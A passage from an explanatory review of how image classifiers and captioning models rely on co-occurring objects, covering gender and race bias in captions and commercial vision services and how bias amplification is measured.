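| Removing co-occurring images | 28.4 / 28.7 | 29.0 / 59.6 | 28.1 / 60.1 |

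Most of the original results held up in the two reruns. In all three runs, reweighting does slightly better than feature splitting on exclusive images, but it loses about five points on co-occurring images, while feature splitting loses less than one. The results for image removal did not hold up. The original study reported a drop to 28.7 on co-occurring images and attributed it to the loss of so much training data, but both reruns got about 60, which makes image removal much like reweighting. The reason for the original figure is unknown.

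In the original results, feature splitting's average improvement came entirely from six pairs of sports equipment and people, which gained 88.5 points of AP in total. The other 14 pairs lost 3.1 points in total, with noticeable drops for cups and clocks. The improvement therefore depends on 118 exclusive test images of skis, balls, snowboards, rackets, skateboards and gloves. The reproduction by Liang and colleagues has the same pattern. They dropped objects with fewer than 30 images, which excluded most of the sports equipment. Across the remaining 14 objects, feature splitting lowered the average exclusive AP by 0.3 points.

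A higher AP doesn't always mean many more detections. In the reproduction, feature splitting doubled the exclusive AP for skateboards, from 21.1 to 42.0. At the usual threshold of 0.5, feature splitting found one unaccompanied skateboard that the standard classifier had missed, and both classifiers missed 11. For microwaves without an oven, it found three more, and both classifiers missed 131.

### Other datasets

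Singh and colleagues also tested the classifiers, without retraining, on UnRel, a set of 1,071 pictures of odd situations such as a dog riding a bike. The standard classifier scored 42.0, separated maps 45.3 and feature splitting 52.1. Of the 20 objects, only cars, buses and skateboards occur in UnRel. Kim and colleagues obtained 43.0, 46.8 and 49.9 for the same three methods. In their results by object, feature splitting raised the score for skateboards, which appear in only 12 UnRel pictures, from 14.5 to 36.7. It raised the score for cars by less than a point and lowered the score for buses by two points.

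DeepFashion labels clothes with attributes such as "striped" and "trapeze" (a flared cut). The metric is top-3 recall, the share of garments with a given attribute for which the model ranks that attribute in its top three. In the original study, feature splitting raised recall from 4.9 to 9.2 on exclusive images and from 17.8 to 20.1 on co-occurring ones. The reproduction also found an improvement on exclusive images, from 7.0 to 12.2. Reweighting did much better in the reproduction, reaching 29.5 on exclusive images and 43.6 on co-occurring ones, but with slightly worse recall over all 250 attributes. The original study gave no reweighting result for DeepFashion, so its comparison left out this stronger method.

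Kim and colleagues did not reproduce the gain on Animals with Attributes, a dataset in which a model learns attributes such as "spots" from 40 kinds of animal and has to recognise them in ten others. The original gain on exclusive images was small, from 19.4 to 20.8, and they found a slight loss, from 19.5 to 19.2. The labels describe whole species rather than individual pictures, so many attributes always occur together and the choice of "companion" is partly arbitrary.

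### Making the missing pictures

All of these methods depend on the few exclusive images that exist. If the training set has only 29 pictures of skis alone, giving them more weight doesn't add any new ones. Shetty and colleagues therefore added edited photographs to the training data, each with one object erased. When they also penalised reversed scores, reversals fell from 34% to 25% overall and from 95% to about 36% for mice, with no loss of ordinary accuracy.

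Plumb and colleagues argue that erasing objects at random can leave the link in place, because it ignores how often the objects originally occurred together. They choose the number of edits so that rackets and people become statistically independent in the training set. They also create equal numbers of edited pictures with and without rackets, so that the classifier doesn't learn to use the grey box over an erased object as a clue to whether a racket is present. On test data reweighted so that companions no longer help, their method raised AP, averaged over the 29 patterns, from 46.2 to 47.3. Feature splitting lowered it to 44.7.

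Erasing the skier from a photograph of a jump leaves the skis hanging in the air. Liang and colleagues instead generate a new picture. They start with a real image of an object with its usual companion, along with the outlines of both, and briefly retrain the image generator Stable Diffusion on that image until it associates a made-up word with the background. They then prompt the generator for, say, a handbag against that background, or a handbag and a dog. It can place the handbag somewhere sensible while keeping the look of the original photograph. A separate network labels the result, and the team keeps the picture only if the network detects the object but not its companion.

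Adding 96,000 such images raised the exclusive mAP from 24.1 to 29.5 and the co-occurring mAP from 64.8 to 66.4. No older method improved both scores in any of the three runs. Accuracy on the 60 other objects also rose, from 72.5 to 73.5. Resemblance to the original photographs seems to matter. With 18,000 images from each generator, the method reached an exclusive mAP of 27.2, compared with 25.6 for the best alternative and 23.9 for prompting Stable Diffusion with just the object. Without the filtering step, the method reached 25.7. The comparison with the older methods is uneven, however, because feature splitting uses neither object outlines nor a generator pretrained on a vast collection of other images.

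It is less clear that the classifier became less dependent on companions. The gap between the two tests shrank only from 40.7 points to 36.9. Pair bias improved for three of the 14 objects that Liang and colleagues examined and hardly changed for the rest, whereas feature splitting improved it for eight. For buses, a typical case, AP rose by 3.7 points without a road and 1.2 with one, while pair bias stayed at about 1.8. The classifier seems mainly to have become better at recognising buses, which is useful but different from relying less on roads. Skis, the paper's opening example, are not among the 14.

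The generator also introduced new associations. When Liang and colleagues asked for a cup without a dining table, it often added a spoon, which was not in the original photograph or the request. When they asked for a wine glass without a person, it tended to put the glass on a dining table. The filter checks only for the object and its listed companion, so it doesn't remove images with these new pairs.

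Image generators can also strengthen associations already in their training data. The usual evidence for this is weaker than it looks. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), for example, found that versions of Stable Diffusion under-represent women by 20 to 31 percentage points compared with US workforce figures, but the generators didn't learn from those figures. In *How I Met Your Bias* (2026), Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues caution against calling such gaps amplification. They trained their own generators on data with a known skew, and found that the same trained generator produced pictures more skewed than its data under some settings and less skewed under others. Making the output follow the requested category more closely increased the skew. With Stable Diffusion and the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", the share of stereotypical portraits varied between 94.9% and 98.7% when only the number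 of generation steps changed. Liang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion's default settings, and other settings might have added more or fewer spoons.

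## People who are mislabelled or missed because of what surrounds them

A person's surroundings can also change how a model labels them. The clearest early test used captioning models, which generate a one-sentence description of a picture. Burns and colleagues suspected that these models often output "man" or "woman" because of a laptop or a kitchen in the picture rather than the person's appearance.

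A captioning model writes one word at a time. One network turns the picture into features, and a second uses these and the words already written to give each word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. When the model mentions a person, it chooses between "man", "woman" and a neutral word such as "person". A classifier with "man" and "woman" on its label list also chooses between them, using the same kind of features. But a captioner can avoid specifying gender by writing "person", and its choice influences the rest of the sentence.

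### Women described as men

Burns and colleagues further trained Show and Tell, a standard captioner, on COCO pictures whose gender labels came from their captions. They counted an error only when the model named the wrong gender, so neutral words were never errors. The table gives the outcomes in per cent for this baseline, two simple remedies, and their own model, Equalizer, with one or both of its added penalties.

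| Model | Women: right / wrong / neutral | Men: right / wrong / neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 46.3 / 34.1 / 19.6 | 75.1 / 4.2 / 20.7 |
| Equal numbers of women and men in training | 47.7 / 33.8 / 18.5 | 75.9 / 4.4 / 19.7 |
| Tenfold penalty on gender words | 60.6 / 29.8 / 9.6 | 87.8 / 7.0 / 5.2 |
| Equalizer, confusion penalty only | 46.0 / 24.8 / 29.1 | 61.1 / 3.5 / 35.4 |
| Equalizer, confidence penalty only | 56.2 / 16.0 / 27.8 | 67.6 / 4.2 / 28.3 |
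| Equalizer, both penalties | 57.4 / 13.0 / 29.6 | 59.0 / 4.6 / 36.4 |

The baseline described a third of the women as men, but rarely made the opposite mistake. Its overall error rate was only 12.8% because most of the people in the test pictures are men. The errors also lowered the ratio of women to men in the captions. In a shorter workshop version of the paper, Burns and colleagues report that the human captions described 47 women for every 100 men, while the baseline's described only 27.

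None of this proves that objects cause the errors, because a captioner that wrote "man" whenever it was unsure would make the same lopsided errors without using the surroundings. The results for individual objects suggest that the baseline both defaults to "man" and relies on objects. Of the human captions that mention a person and an umbrella, 40% use a female word, compared with 64% of the baseline's, which defaulting to "man" can't explain. The baseline makes the opposite error with kitchens. It describes only 0.59 women per man in pictures that show 0.95, even though "kitchen" is one of the words most associated with women in the training captions. For motorcycles, the share of captions with a male word rises from 40% in the human captions to 81% in the baseline's, but some of that rise may come from the model writing "man" where people had written "rider" or "person".

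Training on equal numbers of women and men hardly helped. Burns and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that this is because individual objects still appear more often with one gender when only the totals are equal. The model may also have retained a bias from its earlier training, which ran for a million steps on the whole of COCO.

In *Women Wearing Lipstick*, Sabir and Padró conclude more narrowly that only gender-specific objects such as lipstick have a strong gender bias in captioning. Their score compares the meaning of a caption with the gender and objects involved. It doesn't count how often a model gets someone's gender wrong, so their finding doesn't directly contradict the umbrella result.

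### Balancing the objects

If objects cause the errors, a captioner should do worse on pictures without the usual pairings of objects and gender. Burns and colleagues built a test set with 500 women and 500 men, and the baseline's error rate rose from 12.8% to 19.3%. But the larger share of women explains nearly all of this increase, because the error rates for women and men in the table already average 19.2%.

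Tang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Captioning Systems*, also balanced the objects. They chose 500 pictures of women and 500 of men so that each type of object was about equally likely to appear with either, which lowered the average bias score from 0.65 to 0.52. Several captioners trained on ordinary COCO data had an average error rate of 7.7% on the ordinary test pictures and 12.1% on the balanced ones. On the balanced pictures, the error rate was 16.7% for women and 7.7% for men.

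Part of this increase also comes from the larger share of women. If there were one woman for every three men, roughly COCO's proportions according to Tang and colleagues, the same two error rates would give an average of 10.0%. The objects could account for the rest, which is about half of the increase. This is good evidence that co-occurrence contributes to the errors, though not as strong as it looks from the headline figures, since pictures of women with skateboards and ties may be harder for other reasons.

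The captioners varied widely in how often they mislabelled women as men. AdapAtt, which learns to focus on different parts of the picture for different words, mislabelled 26.8% of women as men but only 3.8% of men as women. Two captioners that used features from an object detector mislabelled about 9% of women as men. The usual quality scores, which measure how closely a caption resembles human ones, did not reflect this difference, and AdapAtt scored well on them. Training three captioners further to raise one of these scores increased their error rate for women by an average of 5.1 percentage points.

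### Which part of the picture matters

Burns and colleagues also checked whether the gender word depended on the person. They divided each picture into a ten-by-ten grid, blacked out one cell at a time, and recorded how far the probability of the correct gender word fell. They counted a hit if the largest fall came from a cell on the person. The baseline scored 42.8%, so in more than half of the pictures the most influential cell was not on the person. A point chosen at random would score 21.3%.

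This test provides the most direct evidence in the study, because it changes the picture and measures the effect. But the cells are coarse, so one that covers a person's edge can also cover the bag they are holding, and a miss doesn't show why the spot matters. The team used heat maps, like the activation maps for skis, to find which objects were linked to the misses. Umbrellas, benches and suitcases came up more often for women, and trucks, couches and pizzas for men. The umbrella result matches a skew in the training captions, but the paper doesn't report whether the captions are also skewed for couches and pizzas.

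### Equalizer

Equalizer adds two penalties to the usual training. For the first, the team used COCO's outlines to cover every person with the picture's average colour. Wherever the human caption says "man" or "woman", the penalty is the difference between the two probabilities:

confusion penalty = | p(woman) − p(man) |

If the model assigns 0.5 to "man" and 0.1 to "woman" for the covered picture, the penalty is 0.4. If it assigns 0.05 to both, the penalty is zero. The model can avoid the penalty only if it stops using what is left in the picture, including the shape of the covered person, to tell the genders apart.

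The second penalty applies to the uncovered picture. For a woman it is

confidence penalty = p(man) ÷ p(woman)

and for a man the reverse. (The formula also adds a tiny constant below the line to prevent division by zero.) With probabilities of 0.2 for "man", 0.5 for "woman" and 0.3 for "person", the penalty is 0.4. With 0.02, 0.05 and 0.93 it is still 0.4, so the model loses nothing by writing "person". Simply increasing the penalty for wrong gender words doesn't leave that option open. In the table, the tenfold penalty almost eliminated neutral words, and the model still got 29.8% of the women wrong.

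Using both penalties reduced the share of women described as men from 34.1% to 13.0%. Overall error fell from 12.8% to 7.0%, and from 19.3% to 8.1% on the test set with equal numbers of women and men. In the workshop version, Equalizer described 44 women for every 100 men, close to the 47 in the human captions.

Some of the improvement came from using neutral words more often. Equalizer used them for 36.4% of the men, up from the baseline's 20.7%, and it got fewer men right. Neutral wording doesn't explain all of the improvement, because in captions that name a gender, the baseline was wrong about the gender of about 42% of the women and Equalizer about 18%. Equalizer scored slightly lower than the baseline on one standard measure of caption quality, 24.3 compared with 25.2.

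Equalizer still relies on the surroundings to some extent. In the workshop version, the strongest point of the heat map fell on the person in 48.7% of pictures, up from 40.7%. When the team covered the people in the test pictures, Equalizer wrote about twice as many male captions as female ones, although the confusion penalty pushes male and female words towards equal probability. With the confidence penalty alone, the ratio was 3.45, and the models without either penalty were even more lopsided.

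### The right gender and the wrong object

Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Gender Debiased Image Captioning*, confirmed that Equalizer reduces gender errors, from 14.6% to 7.8% in their test, but found that it can introduce other errors. For a picture of a woman with a baby elephant, the original captioner wrote "man" but got the elephant right, while Equalizer wrote "a woman in a bikini standing next to a dog". For another picture, the original captioner described a man and a woman standing together, and Equalizer described a man in a suit holding a laptop. The same team had already reported in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning* (2022) that Equalizer adds words such as "suit" and "tie" for men when the picture contains no evidence of either.

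To measure the effect, Hirota and colleagues deleted the gender words from the captions and trained a second model to guess the person's gender from what remained. They did the same with human captions and compared the results. The original captioner's sentences revealed slightly more about gender than the human ones, with a score of 1.4. Equalizer raised the score to 6.8. Its penalties apply only to the choice of gender word, so they do not discourage a stereotyped object later in the sentence.

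Captioners make this kind of gender-to-object error easily because they generate text one word at a time. Bhargava counted 2,658 training captions containing "a man in a", of which 433 continue with "suit". After those four words, "suit" is a likely next word whatever the man is wearing. The captioner Bhargava studied described men as wearing suits and ties in three pictures that show neither. A multi-label classifier doesn't output words in sequence, so it can't make the error in this way, but it can still learn that people who look like men tend to wear suits.

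To isolate the effect of gender words, Bhargava also compared two otherwise identical captioners, one trained on ordinary captions and the other on captions with all gender words replaced by neutral ones. Bhargava then neutralised the gender words in the first captioner's output, so that only the other words could differ. On the full test set, the two matched human captions equally well. On 182 pictures with unusual pairings, such as a woman with a snowboard or a man knitting, the captioner trained without gender words did better. Its score on CIDEr, a measure of similarity to human captions, was 0.91 against 0.85 for the pictures of women and 0.86 against 0.73 for those of men. The set is small, but the difference is hard to explain unless the first captioner had linked gender words to the rest of the sentence.

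### Pictures that don't show a gender

Some pictures don't show enough of a person for anyone to tell their gender. Bhargava collected 134 test pictures in which at least four of the five human captions use a neutral word. The ordinary captioner used gendered words for 66 of them, "male" words for 55 and "female" words for 11. That is five men for every woman, compared with about two men for every woman in the training pictures where gender is clear. The captioner called a person on a motorcycle a man and a small child holding a purple flower a little girl.

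Motorcycles and flowers may not fully explain these guesses. In another of Bhargava's experiments, a separate gender classifier received only the part of the picture inside a box around the person. It named a gender even more often, for 70 of the 133 unclear pictures in its results, so surroundings aren't necessary for such guesses. Its guesses were less skewed, however, with 48 men and 22 women. Removing the background could explain the difference, but so could the training, which penalised mistakes about women three times as heavily as mistakes about men. Some of the pictures may not be unclear, since people sometimes write "person" when the gender is obvious.

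Such guesses can improve a captioner's score. Hirota and colleagues built LIBRA, a program that rewrites finished captions to remove both kinds of gender bias. It lowered gender errors for most captioners but raised them from 3.0% to 4.6% for OSCAR. Many of the new errors involved people who weren't visible enough to identify. In one picture of a skateboarder, OSCAR wrote "man", which matched the label, and LIBRA changed it to "girl". More than 90% of the people identified by gender and pictured with skateboards in COCO are men, so a captioner that always guesses "man" for skateboarders will usually be marked right. OSCAR also wrote "man" for a woman on a surfboard, another object that appears mostly with men.

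More recent captioning models also rely more on the surroundings when the person is hidden. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (Nair, Tokas and Kerner, 2025) tested BLIP with a directional measure of amplification that runs from −100 to 100. A score of zero means that objects influence the choice of gender no more in BLIP's captions than in human ones. BLIP scored 10 on whole pictures, 29 with the person's outline filled in, and 33 with a box over the person. The human captions describe the uncovered pictures, so BLIP had less information than the human captioners when the person was hidden. For skin tone, the score rose from 16 to 31, but another measure moved in the opposite direction, so that result depends on the measure used.

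### Politicians in commercial services

Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems*, tested Google Cloud Vision, a commercial online service that could at the time report men and women as objects in a picture. They used official portraits of members of the US Congress and pictures that the members had posted on Twitter. The service found a woman in 75.5% of the women's portraits and a man in 85.8% of the men's. In 9,250 of the Twitter pictures, it found 45.3% of the men whom crowd workers saw, but only 25.8% of the women. It rarely reported people who weren't there.

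Surroundings are a poor explanation for the gap in the portraits. The politicians fill most of the frame, face the camera and wear business clothes, usually in front of a plain background with at most a flag or two. Context may partly explain the wider gap on Twitter, where the pictures vary much more. But the people in those pictures may also differ in size, pose and visibility. Schwemmer and colleagues didn't separate these causes, and outsiders don't know which pictures Google trained on.

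The portraits are more informative about the labels, because all the politicians have the same job. The researchers sorted the labels into categories and adjusted for age, race and party. Women averaged 5.3 labels about their bodies or physical traits, compared with 1.8 for men. Men averaged 4.7 labels about occupations, compared with 3 for women. "Television presenter" was the only occupation that Google's service gave to women more often than to men. Men were more likely to get "spokesperson", "military officer" or "white collar worker".

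Many of these labels are correct, and crowd workers mostly agreed with the labels on the Twitter pictures. The bias is in which correct labels the service returns. It gave the label "hairstyle" to more than half of the women and hardly any of the men, although women were only 1.1 times as likely to have visible hair. It labelled over 90% of the women and under 25% of the men as smiling. The researchers counted smiles on 91% of the women and 86% of the men, but they warn that it is often hard to decide what counts as a smile.

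Other services made outright mistakes. Microsoft's returned "kitchen" and "cake" for portraits of women that contained neither, and Amazon's returned "home decor". Amazon's also labelled some women "teen" or "kid", although nobody in the dataset was younger than 34. We would expect a model that had learned to associate women with kitchens to return "kitchen" for some of these portraits. But this explanation is a guess, because nobody outside the companies can count the kitchens in the training data or retrain the services without them.

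In February 2020, Google told developers that its image recognition service would label everyone "person" (The Next Web, *Google drops gender labels from image recognition to reduce bias*, 2020). It explained that "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance" and cited its principle of avoiding unfair bias (VentureBeat, *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API*). Biometric Update's *Google responds to limitations of gender labels in facial analysis* discussed the decision alongside a 2019 University of Colorado Boulder study, which tested commercial services on more than 2,000 Instagram pictures. It reported that facial analysis software misclassified about 30% of trans men and never classified a non-binary person correctly.

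A service without gender labels can still make gender-to-object errors, such as adding the label "kitchen" to a woman's portrait. It can also still fail to detect a woman in a crowd. Schwemmer and colleagues note that companies change their services often, so their figures describe the services as they were at the time of the study.

### Basketball and race

A model can also tie objects to attributes other than gender. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, Stock and Cisse (2017) examined how a classifier trained on ImageNet to give each picture one of a thousand labels recognised basketball. They altered the pixels of test pictures in tiny steps designed to cause a mistake. They treated a picture as typical of what the classifier had learned if the classifier still labelled it "basketball" after ten steps, and as atypical if a single step changed the label.

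| Basketball pictures | At least one Black person | At least one white person |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | 53% | 55% |
| Typical for the classifier | 78% | 44% |
| Atypical for the classifier | about 20% | 90% |

Black and white people appear almost equally often in the training pictures for basketball, but not in the pictures the classifier treats as most typical. Stock and Cisse also found pairs of similar photographs online that differed mainly in the skin colour of the people. The classifier labelled every picture with a Black person "basketball" and gave the matching pictures other labels. They hand-picked only a few pairs, and real photographs always differ in other ways too.

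Stock and Cisse call the cause unclear but suggest that Black people may be more common in the basketball pictures than in the rest of ImageNet. Suppose that 5% of the other pictures include a Black person and 60% include a white person (invented figures). Black people would then appear more than ten times as often in basketball pictures as elsewhere (53% against 5%), so their presence would be strong evidence for "basketball". White people would appear slightly less often there than elsewhere (55% against 60%), so their presence would be weak evidence against it. A model can therefore use race as a cue even when the pictures under one label include Black and white people about equally often. This explanation fits the results, but Stock and Cisse didn't count the people in the other classes or retrain the classifier on different proportions.

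The classifier also often labelled pictures of Asian people dressed in red as "ping-pong ball" and pictures of street lamps against a blue sky as "traffic light".

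## Measuring amplification by counting pairs

A classifier that often labels women at keyboards "man" pairs keyboards with men even more often than the data does. In 2017 Zhao and colleagues proposed a way to measure this increase without checking which predictions are wrong. They count how often labels appear together in the training data and in the predictions, then compare the counts.

### The change in bias score

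For each pair of an object o and a gender g, the measure uses two bias scores. One, b*(o, g), comes from the training labels. The other, b̃(o, g), comes from the labels that the trained classifier predicts for new images. The measure is the average difference:

mean amplification = (1 ÷ number of objects) × Σ [b̃(o, g) − b*(o, g)]

The sum (Σ) includes only pairs whose training score is above 1 divided by the number of groups, which is 0.5 for two genders. Each object is therefore counted once, with the gender it mostly appears with in training. A positive result means these majorities have grown on average.

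The paper's main example is cooking. Women are the agents in about 67% of imSitu's training images of cooking and in 84% of the classifier's predictions, so cooking contributes 0.84 − 0.67 = 0.17. The abstract describes the same change as a disparity between the genders, with cooking "over 33% more likely" to involve women than men in the training set and the disparity growing to 68%. These figures are the differences between women's and men's shares, which are 67 − 33 = 34 points in the training set and 84 − 16 = 68 points in the predictions. They are not ratios, since women outnumber men by two to one in the training images and by more than five to one in the predictions. The difference grows by twice as much as the bias score because every point women gain is a point men lose.

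Across imSitu's 212 verbs, mean amplification was 0.050 on the development set (images set aside for tuning) and 0.042 on the test set. The men's score for "serving" fell from 0.402 in training to 0.122 in the predictions, while the score for "tuning" rose from 0.878 to 1, meaning that every predicted agent was a man. Verbs with a training score above 0.7 towards either gender had a mean amplification of 0.072. However, the classifier amplified the skew of only 97 verbs (45.75%). The paper also reports that 154 verbs had scores more than 0.05 away from their training scores, so at least 57 verbs moved that far against their original skew.

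For COCO, the text gives a mean amplification of 0.036 on the development set, but the results table lists 0.032 for the development set and 0.040 for the test set. The 0.036 is halfway between these values and may be their average. The classifier amplified the bias for 65.67% of the objects, and objects with a training score above 0.7 had a mean amplification of 0.081. Keyboards and computer mice each moved more than 0.1 further towards men, while knives, forks and spoons moved further towards women.

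### Painters, ovens and keyboards

Wang and Russakovsky kept the idea of comparing labels with predictions but raised three objections to the formula. One is that it tracks only the majority gender, so equally harmful mistakes can get very different scores. In an example adapted from theirs, there are 50 pictures of women, 40 of them painting, and 50 pictures of men, 10 of them painting. Women are 40 of the 50 painters, so their bias score for painting is 40 ÷ 50 = 0.80. If a classifier overlooks all ten male painters, the score rises to 40 ÷ 40 = 1.00, an amplification of 0.20. If it instead mistakes the ten other women for painters, the score rises only to 50 ÷ 60 = 0.83, an amplification of 0.03. Both classifiers make ten mistakes, all of which strengthen the link between women and painting. With three groups, the measure can be zero for a classifier that predicts painting for everyone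 in one group and no one in another.

The formula also ignores men's base rate of about 0.71, so it treats ovens, with a bias score of 0.56, as linked to men rather than women. In the predictions that Zhao and colleagues released, men's share for ovens was 0.10 lower than in the labels. The classifier had strengthened the link between women and ovens, but the formula counted this as a reduction in bias. The same can happen to any object with a score between 0.5 and the base rate, which includes about 32 of the 57 objects that lean towards men.

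The remaining objection is that a change in the number of pairs can come from the gender predictions or the object predictions, and the count doesn't show which. The keyboard's score towards men rose from 0.70 in the labels to 0.83 in the predictions. Wang and Russakovsky traced this rise to the gender predictor, but the object predictor may also have contributed. In pictures that actually contain a keyboard, the share of "man" answers was 0.78, which doesn't account for the whole rise to 0.83, and the paper doesn't report how often the classifier missed keyboards in pictures of women.

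### A score for each direction

Their replacement is the directional measure, which has separate versions for gender-to-object and object-to-gender errors:

directional amplification = (1 ÷ (number of groups × number of objects)) × Σ [y × Δ + (1 − y) × (−Δ)]

The sum now runs over every pair of a group and an object, and the terms are:

- y is 1 if the group and the object appear together more often than they would if they were unrelated, that is, if P(group and object) > P(group) × P(object) in the training labels. Otherwise y is 0.
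- For gender-to-object errors, Δ = P(object predicted | group present) − P(object present | group present).
- For object-to-gender errors, Δ = P(group predicted | object present) − P(group present | object present).

The vertical bar means "among images with". Both versions of Δ fix one true label and measure how far the predicted rate of the other label is from its true rate. The y term corrects for the base rate. The second half of the sum counts a weakened negative link as a reduction in bias and a strengthened one as amplification.

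In the invented dataset used earlier to explain base rates, ovens appear with 55 of the 700 men and 45 of the 300 women. If ovens and gender were unrelated, 70 of the 100 ovens would appear with men. Only 55 do, so y is 0 for men and 1 for women. If a classifier answers "man" for 50 of the 100 oven pictures, Δ is −0.05 for men and +0.05 for women. The formula reverses the sign for men, so both terms are +0.05 and the object-to-gender score for ovens is 0.05. For the same answers, the 2017 measure gives −0.05 if the classifier finds exactly the right ovens.

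The directional measure has two drawbacks. Unlike the 2017 measure, it needs true labels for the test images. It also switches abruptly from y = 0 to y = 1. The keyboard's score of 0.70 is so close to men's base rate that a few pictures could change whether extra men at keyboards count as amplification or as a reduction.

Missed objects can also distort the scores. Suppose the classifier finds two thirds of the ovens, regardless of who is in the picture. The rate of predicted ovens falls from 15% to 10% for women and from 7.9% to 5.2% for men. The gender-to-object score is then about −0.012, as if the classifier had reduced the bias, although it treats both genders alike. Wang and Russakovsky limit such effects by choosing thresholds at which the classifier predicts each label about as often as it really occurs. They also warn against comparing the sizes of the two directional scores, since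 only scores for the same direction and dataset are comparable.

### Covering people step by step

To check that the two scores measure different things, Wang and Russakovsky trained a VGG16 network to predict gender and the 66 objects from three versions of COCO: one with whole pictures, one with a noisy mask over each person, and one with a full mask over each person. The less of a person is visible, the less their appearance can influence the network's object predictions, and the more its gender predictions must depend on the objects. The table gives averages over five training runs, with 95% confidence intervals that indicate how far each average might be off because of chance differences between runs.

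| Measure | Whole picture | Noisy mask | Full mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 measure | 0.0101 ± 0.0040 | 0.0141 ± 0.0080 | 0.0193 ± 0.0055 |
| Gender-to-object | 0.0009 ± 0.0017 | −0.0042 ± 0.0014 | −0.0051 ± 0.0019 |
| Object-to-gender | 0.0267 ± 0.0127 | 0.0425 ± 0.0089 | 0.0491 ± 0.0092 |

As expected, the gender-to-object score falls as more of the person is covered, and the object-to-gender score rises. The 2017 measure also rises, so a developer who used it alone would conclude only that covering people makes the bias worse. The intervals for the noisy and full masks overlap, so only the difference between whole and covered pictures is reliable. On whole pictures, the gender-to-object score is indistinguishable from zero.

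The scores behind these averages differ widely between objects. With whole pictures, the object-to-gender score for keyboards was 1.6 ± 3.4 percentage points, so this network showed no clear amplification for the object that had been the main example of it. With a full mask, the keyboard score rose to 31.2, while the score for spoons fell from −2.9 to −15.3.

Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, repeated the test with a newer type of network, a vision transformer (ViT), and a smaller selection of COCO with 12 objects, none more than three times as common with one gender as with the other. They covered the people in the pictures in three steps. The object-to-gender score rose at every step, from −0.023 for whole pictures to 0.060 with a box over the person. The 2017 measure stayed within 0.002 of zero until the last step, when it rose to 0.015. As a separate check, they estimated how much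 of each gender prediction came from pixels outside the person. That share rose from 38% to 52%, in line with the object-to-gender score.

They also built a balanced selection in which each of the 12 objects appeared equally often with men and women. Both measures were then zero at every step. The 2017 measure was zero because it has no pairs to add up when every bias score is exactly 0.5. In the object-to-gender version of the directional measure, y is 0 for both genders, so any gain in men's share cancels an equal loss in women's. But the network still used the background. The share of the gender prediction that came from outside the person rose from 46% to 49%, and in one picture the network focused on skis and ski poles, which were not among the 12 labelled objects. Neither measure can detect amplification through unlabelled objects. Partly for this reason, some researchers instead measure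 how well a second model can guess gender from the predictions.

### Too many men

Almost all of the original COCO result depends on the threshold. The model answered "man" for 75.6% of images, though the true share was 71.2%. When Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the threshold to correct this surplus, the 2017 measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001. The original paper's repair, which limited the gender ratios across all predictions, only reduced it to 0.021.

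The 2017 measure can be positive even when no object influences the classifier's answers. Suppose a classifier mistakes 15% of women for men, whatever objects are in the picture, and never makes the opposite mistake. This alone would raise the share of "man" answers from 71.2% to about 75.6%. For an object that appears with men 65% of the time, the share of men would rise to about 70%, because 15% of the remaining 35% switch. For an object that appears with women 60% of the time, the share of women would fall to 51%. If 57 objects behave like the first and nine like the second, the measure comes to about 0.03.

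But such indiscriminate mistakes can't explain the whole pattern. They should affect the most male-skewed objects least, since few women appear with them. A score of 0.80 would rise by only 0.03. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite, with an average rise of 0.081 for the most skewed objects, so the objects probably influenced some of the answers. The corrected average of 0.001 may combine increases for some objects with decreases for others, but Wang and Russakovsky don't break it down by object.

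### Later classifiers trained on COCO

Not every classifier trained on COCO shows amplification on the 2017 measure. In their 2023 study, Zhao, Andrews and Xiang trained an ordinary classifier without any repair, as a baseline. It scored −0.6 ± 0.3 on a scale multiplied by 100, or −0.006 on the original scale, so on average it slightly weakened the pairings in its data.

The table compares this result with those of the other COCO classifiers that had no repair and were given whole pictures. A dash means the study did not give a score.

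| Classifier | Objects | 2017 measure | Object-to-gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2017 (test set) | 66 | 0.040 | – |
| Original with the corrected threshold | 66 | 0.001 | – |
| VGG16, 2021 | 66 | 0.010 ± 0.004 | 0.027 ± 0.013 |
| ResNet-50, 2023 | 52 | −0.006 ± 0.003 | 0.022 ± 0.004 |
| ViT, 2024 | 12 | 0.0001 | −0.023 |

The 2023 baseline had the same kind of backbone as the original but was not an exact replication. It used 52 objects, a longer list of gender words for reading the captions, and no explicit terms for object-gender pairs. Even so, the claim that training on COCO amplifies gender skews by about four percentage points does not hold in general, because the size and even the sign of the effect depend on the threshold, the network and the choice of objects.

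A narrower claim about object-to-gender errors has better support. Two networks had object-to-gender scores of 0.027 and 0.022, both clearly above zero, while their gender-to-object scores were close to zero. The two sets of scores are only roughly comparable, because the 2023 study compared predictions with training labels and the 2021 study compared them with test labels. The ViT is an exception, perhaps because its 12 objects exclude the most skewed ones.

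The original result has held up better for imSitu. The 2023 baseline, which used 361 verbs and an added label for indoors or outdoors, scored 0.025 ± 0.001 on the 2017 measure, about half the original figure. But its score for the influence of activities on gender was −0.003 ± 0.001, so whether the classifier amplified the bias depends on the measure.

Part of the difficulty is that positive and negative scores cancel when averaged. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang trained another imSitu classifier on data balanced for each activity, and its average activity-to-gender score, multiplied by 100, was 0.7 ± 0.1. Averaging the absolute values instead gave 11.9 ± 0.1. They recommend this unsigned version, partly because it has a clear ideal value of zero. With signed scores, it isn't obvious whether a large negative value is good. For example, 52% of the people typing in imSitu are women, and a classifier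 with negative amplification would under-report them.

The unsigned version has its own weakness, since it adds up random errors that would otherwise cancel, so a classifier with no systematic bias would still score above zero if many of the objects were rare. The study suggests reporting both versions, which at least shows how much cancellation there is.

### Training the same model twice

Some differences between classifiers are no larger than the differences between repeated training runs of the same classifier. In *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?*, Qian, Pham and colleagues (2021) trained each model 16 times with the same data, image order, starting weights and random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). Only the software made the runs differ, for example through rounding when a computer does many calculations in parallel.

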